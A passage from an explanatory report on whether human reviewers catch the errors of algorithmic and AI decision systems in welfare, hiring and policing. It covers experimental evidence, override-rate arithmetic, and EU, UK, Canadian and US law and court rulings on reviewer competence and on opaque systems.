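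One group of 460 decided alone. Another 477 had advice from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and gave better grades to men and, less strongly, to Germans. The remaining 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that left out both characteristics. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many plus or minus signs an applicant got for being male or female.

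The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who worked without AI tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared among those who used the fair AI, while those who used the generic AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The professionals' own preferences affected their decisions about as strongly with either AI as without one.

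But they did not follow the AI very closely. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Reviewers can disagree with a system constantly and still pass on its discriminatory bias if it shifts each decision slightly in the same direction.

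Gaudeul and colleagues link their results to earlier research on selective reliance, including two experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. Participants in those experiments saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no general automation bias and no significant difference between the effects of predictions from an algorithm and those from a human expert. But participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If caseworkers behave in the same way, they are least likely to question unfavourable predictions about applicants from such minorities, who most need a sceptical reviewer.

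### When review adds errors

A review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The review also found that the combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and better than either when it was not. Wilson and colleagues infer from this that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That probably goes too far, since a combination can fall short of the AI and still beat an unaided person, as it did in Green and Chen's experiment.

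An example with invented numbers shows how the same reviewer can help with one system and do harm with another. Suppose a benefits program grants or refuses 1,000 claims and gets 50 of them wrong. The caseworker corrects 15 of the 50 errors but also changes 19 of the 950 decisions that were right. That leaves 54 errors, 35 that she missed and 19 that she made, which is four more than if no one had reviewed the decisions.

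Write $e$ for the share of outputs that are wrong, $h$ for the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ for the share of right outputs that she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if $he > f(1-e)$, which is the same as

$$e > \frac{f}{h+f}$$

In the example, $h$ is 0.30 and $f$ is 0.02, so the caseworker is useful only if more than 6.25% of the outputs are wrong. With the same skills and different programs, she would get these results:

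| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | She corrects | She spoils | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
| 200 | 60 | 16 | 156 |

In the table, her skills are the same whatever the program, though in practice they probably vary somewhat. All errors also count equally. If the 15 corrections saved families from eviction and the 19 new errors were overpayments, the office might reasonably think the review worthwhile. But it would have to know the effect of each error, and few offices could produce such a table for their own decisions.

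### How often reviewers change the output

Offices can more easily measure the share of outputs their staff change, called the *override rate*. In the example, the caseworker changed 34 of 1,000 outputs, so the override rate is 3.4%.

Clerks at Polish job centres overrode a computer's decisions at one of the lowest rates on record. The government introduced a scoring system in 2014 that used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three profiles, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About 30% were placed in the third profile, for people with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and in practice got very little help. Clerks could reject the computer's choice, but early statistics indicate that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

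The rate of changes alone does not prove that the clerks were rubber-stamping. If the computer had been right 99.5% of the time, a perfect clerk would have changed 1 profile in 200. The rate also leaves out anything a clerk did before the computer calculated the profile. In the interview, a clerk asked about the main obstacle to finding work and matched the answer to one of 22 options, which left some room to steer the result. AlgorithmWatch reports that practice varied a great deal. In many areas the computer's profile was final, in others it was one part of a broader assessment, and some staff adjusted the outcome to match what the unemployed person expected.

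Clerks accepted more than 99% of the system's outputs, but the circumstances are better evidence of rubber-stamping than the rate itself. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. They also had little faith in the system. In the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Agreement with the system is therefore a poor explanation for the high acceptance rate.

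Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, often departed from the tool's recommendations. From 2011 the state required them to consider a risk assessment before deciding on pretrial release. Green and Chen cite an evaluation which found that the tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The actual rate of such releases rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back toward its old level. At the peak, at least 55 in every 100 defendants did not get the release that the tool recommended. These judges were not rubber-stamping the recommendations, but the high rate of disagreement does not prove that they reviewed them well. They may have known things that the tool did not, or they may have carried on as before. The evaluation found no effect on racial disparities.

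Interviews in Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* suggest that front-line officials most often combine algorithmic tools with their own judgement, less often ignore them, and rarely defer to them. People may not like to admit that they defer to a computer, although Green and Chen's participants could generally tell how strongly the score had influenced them. They could not tell whether it had made them more accurate, and an interview would not reveal that either.

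To find out whether review works, an office has to have someone decide a random sample of files again, including files the reviewer left unchanged, without seeing the score or the first decision. In the example, the 966 outputs that the caseworker accepted contain 35 errors, so a sample of 100 of them would include three or four. Of the 34 that she changed, 19 are now wrong. Her override rate would still be 3.4% if all 34 changes had corrected wrong outputs, leaving 16 errors, or if all 34 had made correct outputs wrong, leaving 84.

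### Why reviewers fail

Complexity explains fewer of these failures than one might expect, and banning systems that are too complex to review would have prevented none of them. The Polish system was secret at first but not very complicated. After the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained and published its questions and scoring rules, some unemployed people understood it well enough to game it. The apartment model was a short formula, and the hiring AI came with a warning and an explanation.

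Lack of time is the most obvious of the other causes. A caseworker with 200 files and an eight-hour day has at most 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check of the rent receipts takes 12 minutes, she can check 40 files and has to approve the other 160 without one. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, the 200 files contain ten errors, and 40 files chosen at random will include two of them on average. Unlike complexity, this problem has a simple but expensive solution, since five caseworkers could check all the files.

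Incentives can discourage even a reviewer who has time from overriding the AI, because a clerk can blame the computer for a mistake only after following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI and some feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers are a small group, but the Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors also suggests that pressure from an employer can discourage overrides.

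Lack of authority is a separate problem. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. In Poland, the clerks formally had the authority, because they had a button for rejecting the profile. The unemployed person had no right to ask for a human decision.

The people in Green and Chen's experiment had authority and a financial incentive. Their main handicap was probably a lack of information, since they saw only the five facts the model had used, plus race and gender, and so had little of value to add. Many reviewers of predictive scores are in this position. A caseworker who only rereads the file usually has no good reason to depart from the score, unlike one who phones the applicant and learns that she was in hospital.

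Language models are likely to make several of these problems worse, because a wrong answer in fluent prose looks much like a right one. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, cite studies from 2021 to 2025 in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and explanations did not reliably fix this. They believe that people rely on AI more with each satisfactory use, and that serious failures are too rare to correct this. Their article is a perspective piece with no experiment of its own, but a simple calculation supports their view by showing how rarely a reviewer might hear of an error. If 1% of outputs are wrong and the office eventually learns the correct answer for one file in a hundred, a caseworker with 200 files a day will hear of a confirmed error about once every 50 working days.

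### Conditions under which review works

The best experimental evidence for well-designed review comes from the same apartment experiments in which readable models gave poor results. The note about unusual apartments helped people who could see the formula, and because the researchers assigned it at random, the note itself very likely made the difference. A benefits office could similarly have its software flag files that look unlike past cases. This would not help with mistakes in ordinary-looking files, and the researchers had the advantage of knowing in advance which apartments were unusual.

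Asking people for their own opinion first may also help. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate each price before they saw the model and again afterward. People who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the apartment's strange layout before they turned to the formula. This evidence is weaker because it compares separate experiments. Also, a caseworker who has to decide every claim before seeing the score saves no time by having one.

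Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers are most useful where they are at least as good at the task as the machine. For a benefits office, that means giving them questions they can settle with evidence the model didn't have, such as whether a receipt is genuine. For language models, Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that the system show the exact passages behind each factual claim and that the human operator justify the decision in their own words. A caseworker can compare a quoted passage with the file however large the model is.

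Gaube and colleagues add conditions that concern the employer more than the interface, namely that reviewers are explicitly assigned the task, trained, and given enough time and the power to intervene. They would judge review by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which an office can't know without measuring errors before and after review. The Commission drew a similar lesson from its own experiment. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and monitoring outcomes continuously instead of relying on individual judgement.

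No one has yet shown in a long field trial that these measures together make caseworkers reliable, but an office could try some of them. If one in five of the 200 daily files ends in a refusal, and the caseworker reviews only the refusals, she has 40 files a day and 12 minutes for each. That gives her time to read the rent receipts before she looks at the score. Wrongful payments would be missed unless somebody else sampled the approvals, but an applicant who can't pay her rent needs a second opinion more urgently than one who was overpaid.

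## What legislation and treaties require of human review

Lawmakers require some of the conditions for effective review, such as training and authority, but have mostly ignored others, such as time. They also disagree about when a person is entitled to a human reviewer.

The European Union (EU) has two main laws on the subject. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the part on automated decisions. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the American memorandum M-25-21 are instructions from central government to federal departments, so they do not directly bind companies or a city's benefits office. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a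 treaty that is not yet in force.

### When a person is entitled to a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automated refusal of housing benefit would qualify. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. Where the exception is contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

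A benefits office would normally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not list the safeguards for that exception. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, includes human intervention and an explanation among the safeguards "in any case", although recitals guide judges without creating duties by themselves.

The word "solely" in Article 22 is difficult because an office can put a person at the end of almost any automated process. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, and usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its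 method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. The judges there saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give her an explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it had only the score. A benefits office that buys scores from an outside company would be in the same position as the lender.

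In December 2023, the CJEU ruled that calculating a person's score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, points out that the Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This matters for people who do not know that a model scored them.

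The judgment does not set a threshold for "strongly". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' description, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Suppose a benefits office gives 1,000 applicants a fraud score above 0.8. If it refuses 980 of them, the case looks like SCHUFA. If caseworkers phone the applicants, check their receipts and refuse 550, the score is probably only decision support. It is hard to say where between those figures a score stops being decision support. The refusal rate is also an imperfect test, because if the score is very accurate, caseworkers who investigate every file could refuse the same 980 applicants as caseworkers who never open one.

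British law has used a different test since February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The 2025 Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). Ministers can make regulations on what does and does not count as meaningful involvement. The Act also drops the general prohibition, so an organisation may take significant decisions automatically if it tells the people affected about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

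Under both tests, an office can avoid the special safeguards by giving a person a large enough role in the decision. That makes sense if the person catches the machine's mistakes, but the experiments on risk scores and hiring advice give little reason to assume that reviewers do. An applicant might lose her right under data protection law to contest a decision because a caseworker spent ten minutes on her file, even if the score still misled the caseworker.

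The AI Act avoids this problem because its main duties depend on what a system is for and apply to decision support as well. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A supplier can sometimes argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as a fraud-scoring system does.

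Canada's Directive likewise covers both systems that assist a decision-maker and systems that replace one. A department first fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. At levels I and II the system may decide without a person, while at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Human review therefore depends heavily on the department's own answers. Level III begins above 50% of the maximum impact score, and a department that takes enough precautions gets a 15% deduction. A system that starts at 58% can thus drop to level II, where nobody has to review its decisions before they take effect.

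M-25-21, a memo the White House budget office issued in April 2025, applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, for example on access to government benefits. "Principal basis" is about as vague as "draws strongly", but an American agency can't avoid the rules just by having an official sign the decision.

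### What the reviewer must be able to do

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to "human intervention" but does not specify who must provide it. In joint guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. Routinely approving the computer's decisions does not count as human intervention. The guidelines are not binding, though courts and regulators take them seriously.

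The AI Act has much more to say about reviewers, and it divides the work between the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it. Under Article 14, as adopted in 2024, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it. To the extent appropriate, the people assigned to this task must be able to do five things:

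- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

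These duties address several of the reasons reviewers fail. A clerk who feared her supervisor, like those in the Polish job centres, could cite Article 26, which requires that reviewers have real authority. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias looks weaker, since the professionals in the European Commission's experiment followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one despite a warning. Neither article sets a minimum time per file, although a caseworker with 2.4 minutes for each could argue that she lacks the necessary support. The articles also don't require deployers to measure whether their reviewers correct more errors than they add.

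The Act specifies how many reviewers are needed for only one kind of system. When a system uses faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Two reviewers who each catch 30% of false matches would together catch 51% if their errors were independent, but that is unlikely because both compare the same two similar faces.

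Under Article 86, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that a deployer based on the output of a listed high-risk system, if the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An office could perhaps comply by writing that the program flagged the file, and that a caseworker then found three months of rent receipts missing and refused the claim for that reason. The applicant could contest the missing receipts, but she still would not know why the program had flagged her, and Article 86 does not clearly entitle her to that information.

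Canada requires more on this point. A federal department that refuses a benefit must give the person a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached the decision. It must also keep the right to access and test software it buys, so that the supplier cannot use trade secrecy to refuse. The American memorandum requires training for the people who operate high-impact AI, suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but it has no general requirement to explain individual decisions. The British Act requires human intervention but does not list the skills the reviewer needs.

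### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

Most of the AI Act's rules on human review do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The dates are now as follows:

| Rule in the AI Act | Date of application |
|---|---|
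| Prohibited uses (Article 5) and staff knowledge of AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Human oversight and deployers' duties (Articles 14 and 26) for listed uses such as welfare | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

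The European Union attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the necessary authorities. Standards matter because the law presumes that a company following them complies. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Companies still have no official standard for what effective human oversight means in practice.

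The Omnibus did not amend or postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to welfare systems until December 2027. The most natural reading is that a welfare applicant cannot use Article 86 yet, although a lawyer could argue that the list of high-risk uses is clear enough to rely on already.

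A public office has even longer, until 2 August 2030, if its system entered service before 2 December 2027 and the design does not change significantly. The 2030 deadline was in the original Act, but the Omnibus moved the cut-off for older systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so more of them qualify. According to the preamble, the grace period also covers later copies of the same type and model. If one city installed a fraud-detection program in November 2027 and another bought the same program in 2029, neither would have to comply before August 2030. Yearly retraining on new cases might count as a significant change, but the preamble does not settle this.

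Article 4 imposes the only duty now in force that directly concerns a reviewer's competence, and the Omnibus weakened it. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she would have liked lawmakers to cut the duties rather than postpone them. The postponement does affect applicants, because until it ends they have no right under the Act to a competent reviewer.

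Her main protection is still Article 22 of the GDPR, which could change too. The Commission separately proposed rewriting the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states' first compromise draft had dropped the idea. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with the European Parliament would follow. Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment stand until those negotiations result in a new law.

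### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe's treaty will bind the states that ratify it, unlike the Commissioner's 2019 Recommendation. Article 8 requires each party to have adequate transparency and oversight requirements suited to the context and risks. Under Article 14, parties must make sure people have accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations caused by AI. They must also make sure that relevant information about systems with a significant potential effect on human rights is documented, given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, shared with the people affected. The information must be enough for those people to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed.

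That test may be stricter than Article 86 of the AI Act, because it depends on whether a person can use the explanation. If a benefits office told the applicant only that her score was 0.83, she could hardly contest the refusal. A counterfactual explanation that mentioned the gap in her rent records might well be enough.

The treaty does not include the right to human review that the Commissioner requested during drafting. Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees" when AI significantly affects human rights, and the official explanatory report gives human review of a decision, before or after it takes effect, as an example. Article 26 is closer to the Commissioner's plan for supervision. It requires each party to have one or more independent and impartial mechanisms to oversee compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The treaty does not specify whether these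 should be courts, agencies, ombudsmen or parliaments.

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău, the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts toward the five required but not toward the three that must come from member states.

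By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, but only one ratification, the EU's. The treaty needs four more to enter into force. Even if four states had ratified it at the end of October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027, so it is not in force in December 2026.

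Governments can also choose how to apply the treaty to private companies. Norway declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to them. The EU declared that it will apply them through the AI Act, and that other EU laws may contribute. A person harmed by a private company's high-risk system in the EU may therefore gain little from the treaty until the postponed parts of the Act apply.

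### When nobody can understand the system

None of these texts contains the Commissioner's 2019 limit on complexity in so many words, though some come fairly close.

Article 13 of the AI Act, which applies on the same postponed dates as Article 14, comes closest to banning systems too complex to check. It requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and a provider may not put a system that cannot meet this requirement on the EU market. But interpreting an output is easier than following how the model calculated it. The provider could argue that a caseworker interprets a fraud score of 0.83 correctly if she knows that about 83 in 100 people with that score had committed fraud. The instructions for use must describe the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that lawmakers expected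 some high-risk systems to lack this ability. Providers of welfare systems also check their own compliance and do not need an outside assessor.

The Act prohibits certain uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, regardless of how complex the system is. A readable points table used for those purposes would be just as illegal as a large neural network. One prohibition covers predicting crimes solely from a person's profile or personality. It might apply to some fraud scores, but only because of what they predict and what they are based on.

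The GDPR addresses the problem indirectly, by requiring anyone who takes an automated decision to give the person affected "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court interpreted that phrase in another credit-scoring case in 2025. An office that cannot obtain this information from its supplier breaks the law if it decides automatically. It could avoid this by having a caseworker take a meaningful part in the decision, even if doing so did not improve her understanding of the model.

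The clearest order to stop using an AI system is in M-25-21, which gave American agencies a year to put minimum practices for high-impact AI in place and requires them to discontinue any system that does not comply. The practices are testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training, oversight, appeals and consultation, but an agency could follow all of them without anyone being able to explain why a system refused a particular person. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work.

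A Canadian department that cannot explain a refusal breaches the Directive, but the Directive does not expressly prohibit systems whose decisions cannot be explained. The Framework Convention requires governments to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but a government could make that assessment and decide against any ban.

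There is a reasonable case for writing the law this way, because legislators can check whether an office has appointed and trained a reviewer more easily than they can define how complex is too complex, and a fixed limit might exclude a very accurate medical system along with a dubious fraud score. But a provider and an office can both comply with the law and still leave the applicant with a reviewer who cannot check the score. A judge could conclude that a right to contest a decision is worthless in that situation and that the office must stop using the system, but would have to infer this because the legislature did not write it into the law.

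### One risk score under EU and UK law

Suppose two benefits offices, one in an EU country and one in the United Kingdom, use the same fraud program. Each runs it on its own files, so each is responsible for both the score and the refusal. The model is a black box, and the files contain no health or other sensitive data. In each office, an applicant scores 0.83, and a caseworker spends about two minutes on the applicant's file and refuses the claim. The offices refuse 980 of every 1,000 applicants who score above 0.8.

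In the EU country, the refusal is very probably an automated decision, because the office draws strongly on the score and the caseworker adds almost nothing. It is unlawful unless a statute authorises such decisions and includes safeguards. Without such a statute, the applicant can challenge the refusal on that ground even if the score was right. In the United Kingdom, the refusal would probably also count as automated, because no human was meaningfully involved. But the office there does not need a statute that specifically permits automation. It may refuse her automatically if it has a lawful basis for using her data, informs her and provides the safeguards.

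The two cases become more similar once she complains. Where the EU country has an authorising statute, both offices must give her access to a person who can change the decision, and information about the program's logic. The reviewer can reverse the refusal by checking her receipts if the problem was a gap in her rent records, and doesn't need to understand the model to do so. But if the refusal rests only on a prediction that she will commit fraud, the reviewer has little to check in either country. Neither law requires the office to stop using the program for that reason.

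If both offices hire more staff, and the caseworkers now phone each applicant, check the documents and refuse only 550 of the 1,000, Article 22 probably no longer applies in the EU country. The British safeguards for automated decisions probably no longer apply either. The applicant keeps her ordinary right to appeal against a refusal of benefits, and in both countries she can still ask what personal data the office holds about her.

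In this second version, the AI Act will eventually give the EU applicant two things that the British Act does not: a reviewer who must by law have competence and authority, and an explanation of the score's role. If the program first comes into service after 2 December 2027, she will have both from the start. If the office already uses it and does not change its design, she may have to wait until August 2030.

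## Court rulings that bar systems no one can explain

The French Constitutional Council issued a ruling close to Mijatović's limit on complexity in June 2018, eleven months before she proposed it. The Council can review a law before the president signs it. A group of senators had asked it to strike down part of a data protection law that let public offices make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The senators argued that some algorithms can revise their own rules, so an office might not know which rules it had applied to a particular person, and nobody could publish those rules in advance.

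The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the provision but set conditions on its use. Under paragraph 69, an office may assess a person by algorithm alone only if the assessment follows rules and criteria the office has defined in advance.

Under paragraph 70, if the housing benefit office were in France and refused claims without a caseworker, it would have to state in its letter that it had used an algorithm and, on request, tell the applicant the algorithm's main characteristics. The algorithm could not use sensitive data. If the applicant appealed to the office, it could not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

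The same paragraph also bars an office from basing any individual decision on an algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without harming certain legally protected interests, including national defence and the detection of offences. A benefits office therefore can't refuse people automatically and then decline to explain the program on the grounds that the explanation would help fraudsters. Suppliers' trade secrets come under a different article of the French code, but an office whose supplier refused to explain its program would probably be in breach of paragraph 71.

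Under paragraph 71, the authority must master the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to them. From this duty, which was already in the law, the Council concluded that an authority may not base an individual administrative decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

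It is hard to explain a complex model in a way that is both detailed and intelligible. An office that scores people with 500 decision trees could print out the answers to all 3,000 questions, but they would be useless to the applicant. If it wrote only that her rent arrears and shared address counted against her, she would understand, but the explanation would leave out nearly everything the model did. An office that used a five-line points table instead could easily give an explanation that was both detailed and intelligible. Read literally, paragraph 71 therefore excludes any model too complex to explain, even if it does not revise itself. But the Council drew that conclusion only for self-revising algorithms, and a judge might accept the main factors and a counterfactual explanation as detailed enough.

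The ruling is narrower than the Commissioner's limit because it covers only decisions that public authorities base on an algorithm alone. Within that area it is much stronger, since French authorities and courts must follow the Council's decisions.

### Self-learning systems and airline passengers

An EU directive requires airlines to send booking data to national police units. Each unit compares passengers with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria", which are profiles of possible terrorists and serious criminals. One profile might pick out passengers on a drug-trafficking route who paid cash for a last-minute ticket. If the software finds a match, an official has to check it by hand before the unit passes the name on.

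The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) arose from a challenge by a Belgian human rights group. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. In paragraph 194, it ruled that the word "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". This ruling depends mostly on the directive's wording, so a law without that word might allow such systems.

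The argument in paragraph 195 is broader because it rests on opacity. If nobody can find out why a program picked out a passenger, the official who reviews the match has little to check, and the passenger can't show that the reason was discriminatory. She may therefore lose her right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The same argument would apply to a benefits applicant, and to a program whose rules never change. However, the Court said only that a match "might" be impossible to understand and that the technology "may" deprive people of a remedy, so it did not hold that every opaque system violates the Charter.

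The Court also required that the criteria not disadvantage ethnic or religious groups, even indirectly, and that they take account of circumstances that suggest innocence as well as guilt. A police unit could look for discrimination by comparing how often the software flags different groups, but it could hardly confirm that a model its staff cannot interpret gives proper weight to signs of innocence.

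### Teachers in Italy and police databases in Germany

The Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, dealt with secrecy more than complexity. The education ministry had used an undisclosed algorithm to assign teachers to posts. In two 2019 judgments, no. 2270 in April and no. 8472 in December, the court accepted that public bodies may automate decisions but required the algorithm to be "knowable". The ministry had to reveal not only the code but also how the developers had built the algorithm, which data it used and what priorities it followed. It also had to translate the formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges could understand.

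The December judgment added two more principles, according to AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo*. A decision with legal or similarly significant effects should not rest on an automated process alone, and those responsible must correct the factors that make the data inaccurate. Lawmakers later wrote all three into the 2023 code on public contracts.

A procedure that matches teachers to posts follows written rules, so the ministry could translate it. A benefits office could not translate 500 decision trees, because their 32,000 numbers do not amount to a rule that a legislator could have written. If applied strictly, the Italian test would therefore also exclude very complex models, although the court was not ruling on one.

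The German Federal Constitutional Court treated opacity as a matter of degree. Its judgment of 16 February 2023 concerned laws in two states that let the police link separate databases and search them for signs of future crimes. According to the court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis for the prevention* (2023), police in Hesse did this thousands of times a year, while Hamburg had not yet used its law. Hesse's software came from Palantir. According to bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court*, it was an ordinary algorithm without AI, but the law's wording would have allowed AI. The judges assessed what the laws permitted rather than what the software could do at the time, so a government cannot defend a sweeping law on the grounds that its current software is simple.

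The Federal Constitutional Court (2023) reasoned that the police need a stronger justification for automated analysis the more seriously it intrudes on people's rights. The intrusion is more serious when the analysis uses more data, makes more errors, is more likely to discriminate or is harder to scrutinise. The police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. If a law lets the police analyse data before specific facts point to a danger from particular people, it must expressly exclude self-learning systems.

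The judges struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep its own, with restrictions, until 30 September 2023 at the latest. GFF, the civil rights organisation that brought the proceedings, lists two more complaints as pending, against rules in Bavaria and Hesse.

This approach is more flexible than the French one. It might let officers use a self-learning system when they have specific evidence of a planned attack, but would not let them use one to look for suspicious patterns in everyone's data. But it also makes an opaque system easier to justify in emergencies, when a wrong match can do an innocent person the most harm.

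### Whether a frozen model escapes

An office can avoid self-learning by training a model on past cases, testing it and then fixing the weights, so that every applicant gets the same version. Lawyers disagree about whether the rulings cover such a frozen model, partly because the CJEU, in paragraph 194, wrote "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if they were the same thing. But engineers use "machine learning" for any model that a computer fits to data, even if it never changes afterwards.

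The argument for allowing frozen models is that their weights are set before they screen any passengers and they modify nothing while in use, so their criteria are pre-determined in the ordinary sense of the word.

In Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (2023), Evelien Brouwer describes the ban more broadly, as applying to the development of the criteria, including their weights. If she is right, freezing a model after training may not be enough, because the computer has already set the criteria. Some lawyers go further and call the judgment a de facto ban on machine learning for this purpose. The directive gives them some support because it requires the police units to set the criteria, and an official who approves thousands of weights she cannot interpret has arguably not done so.

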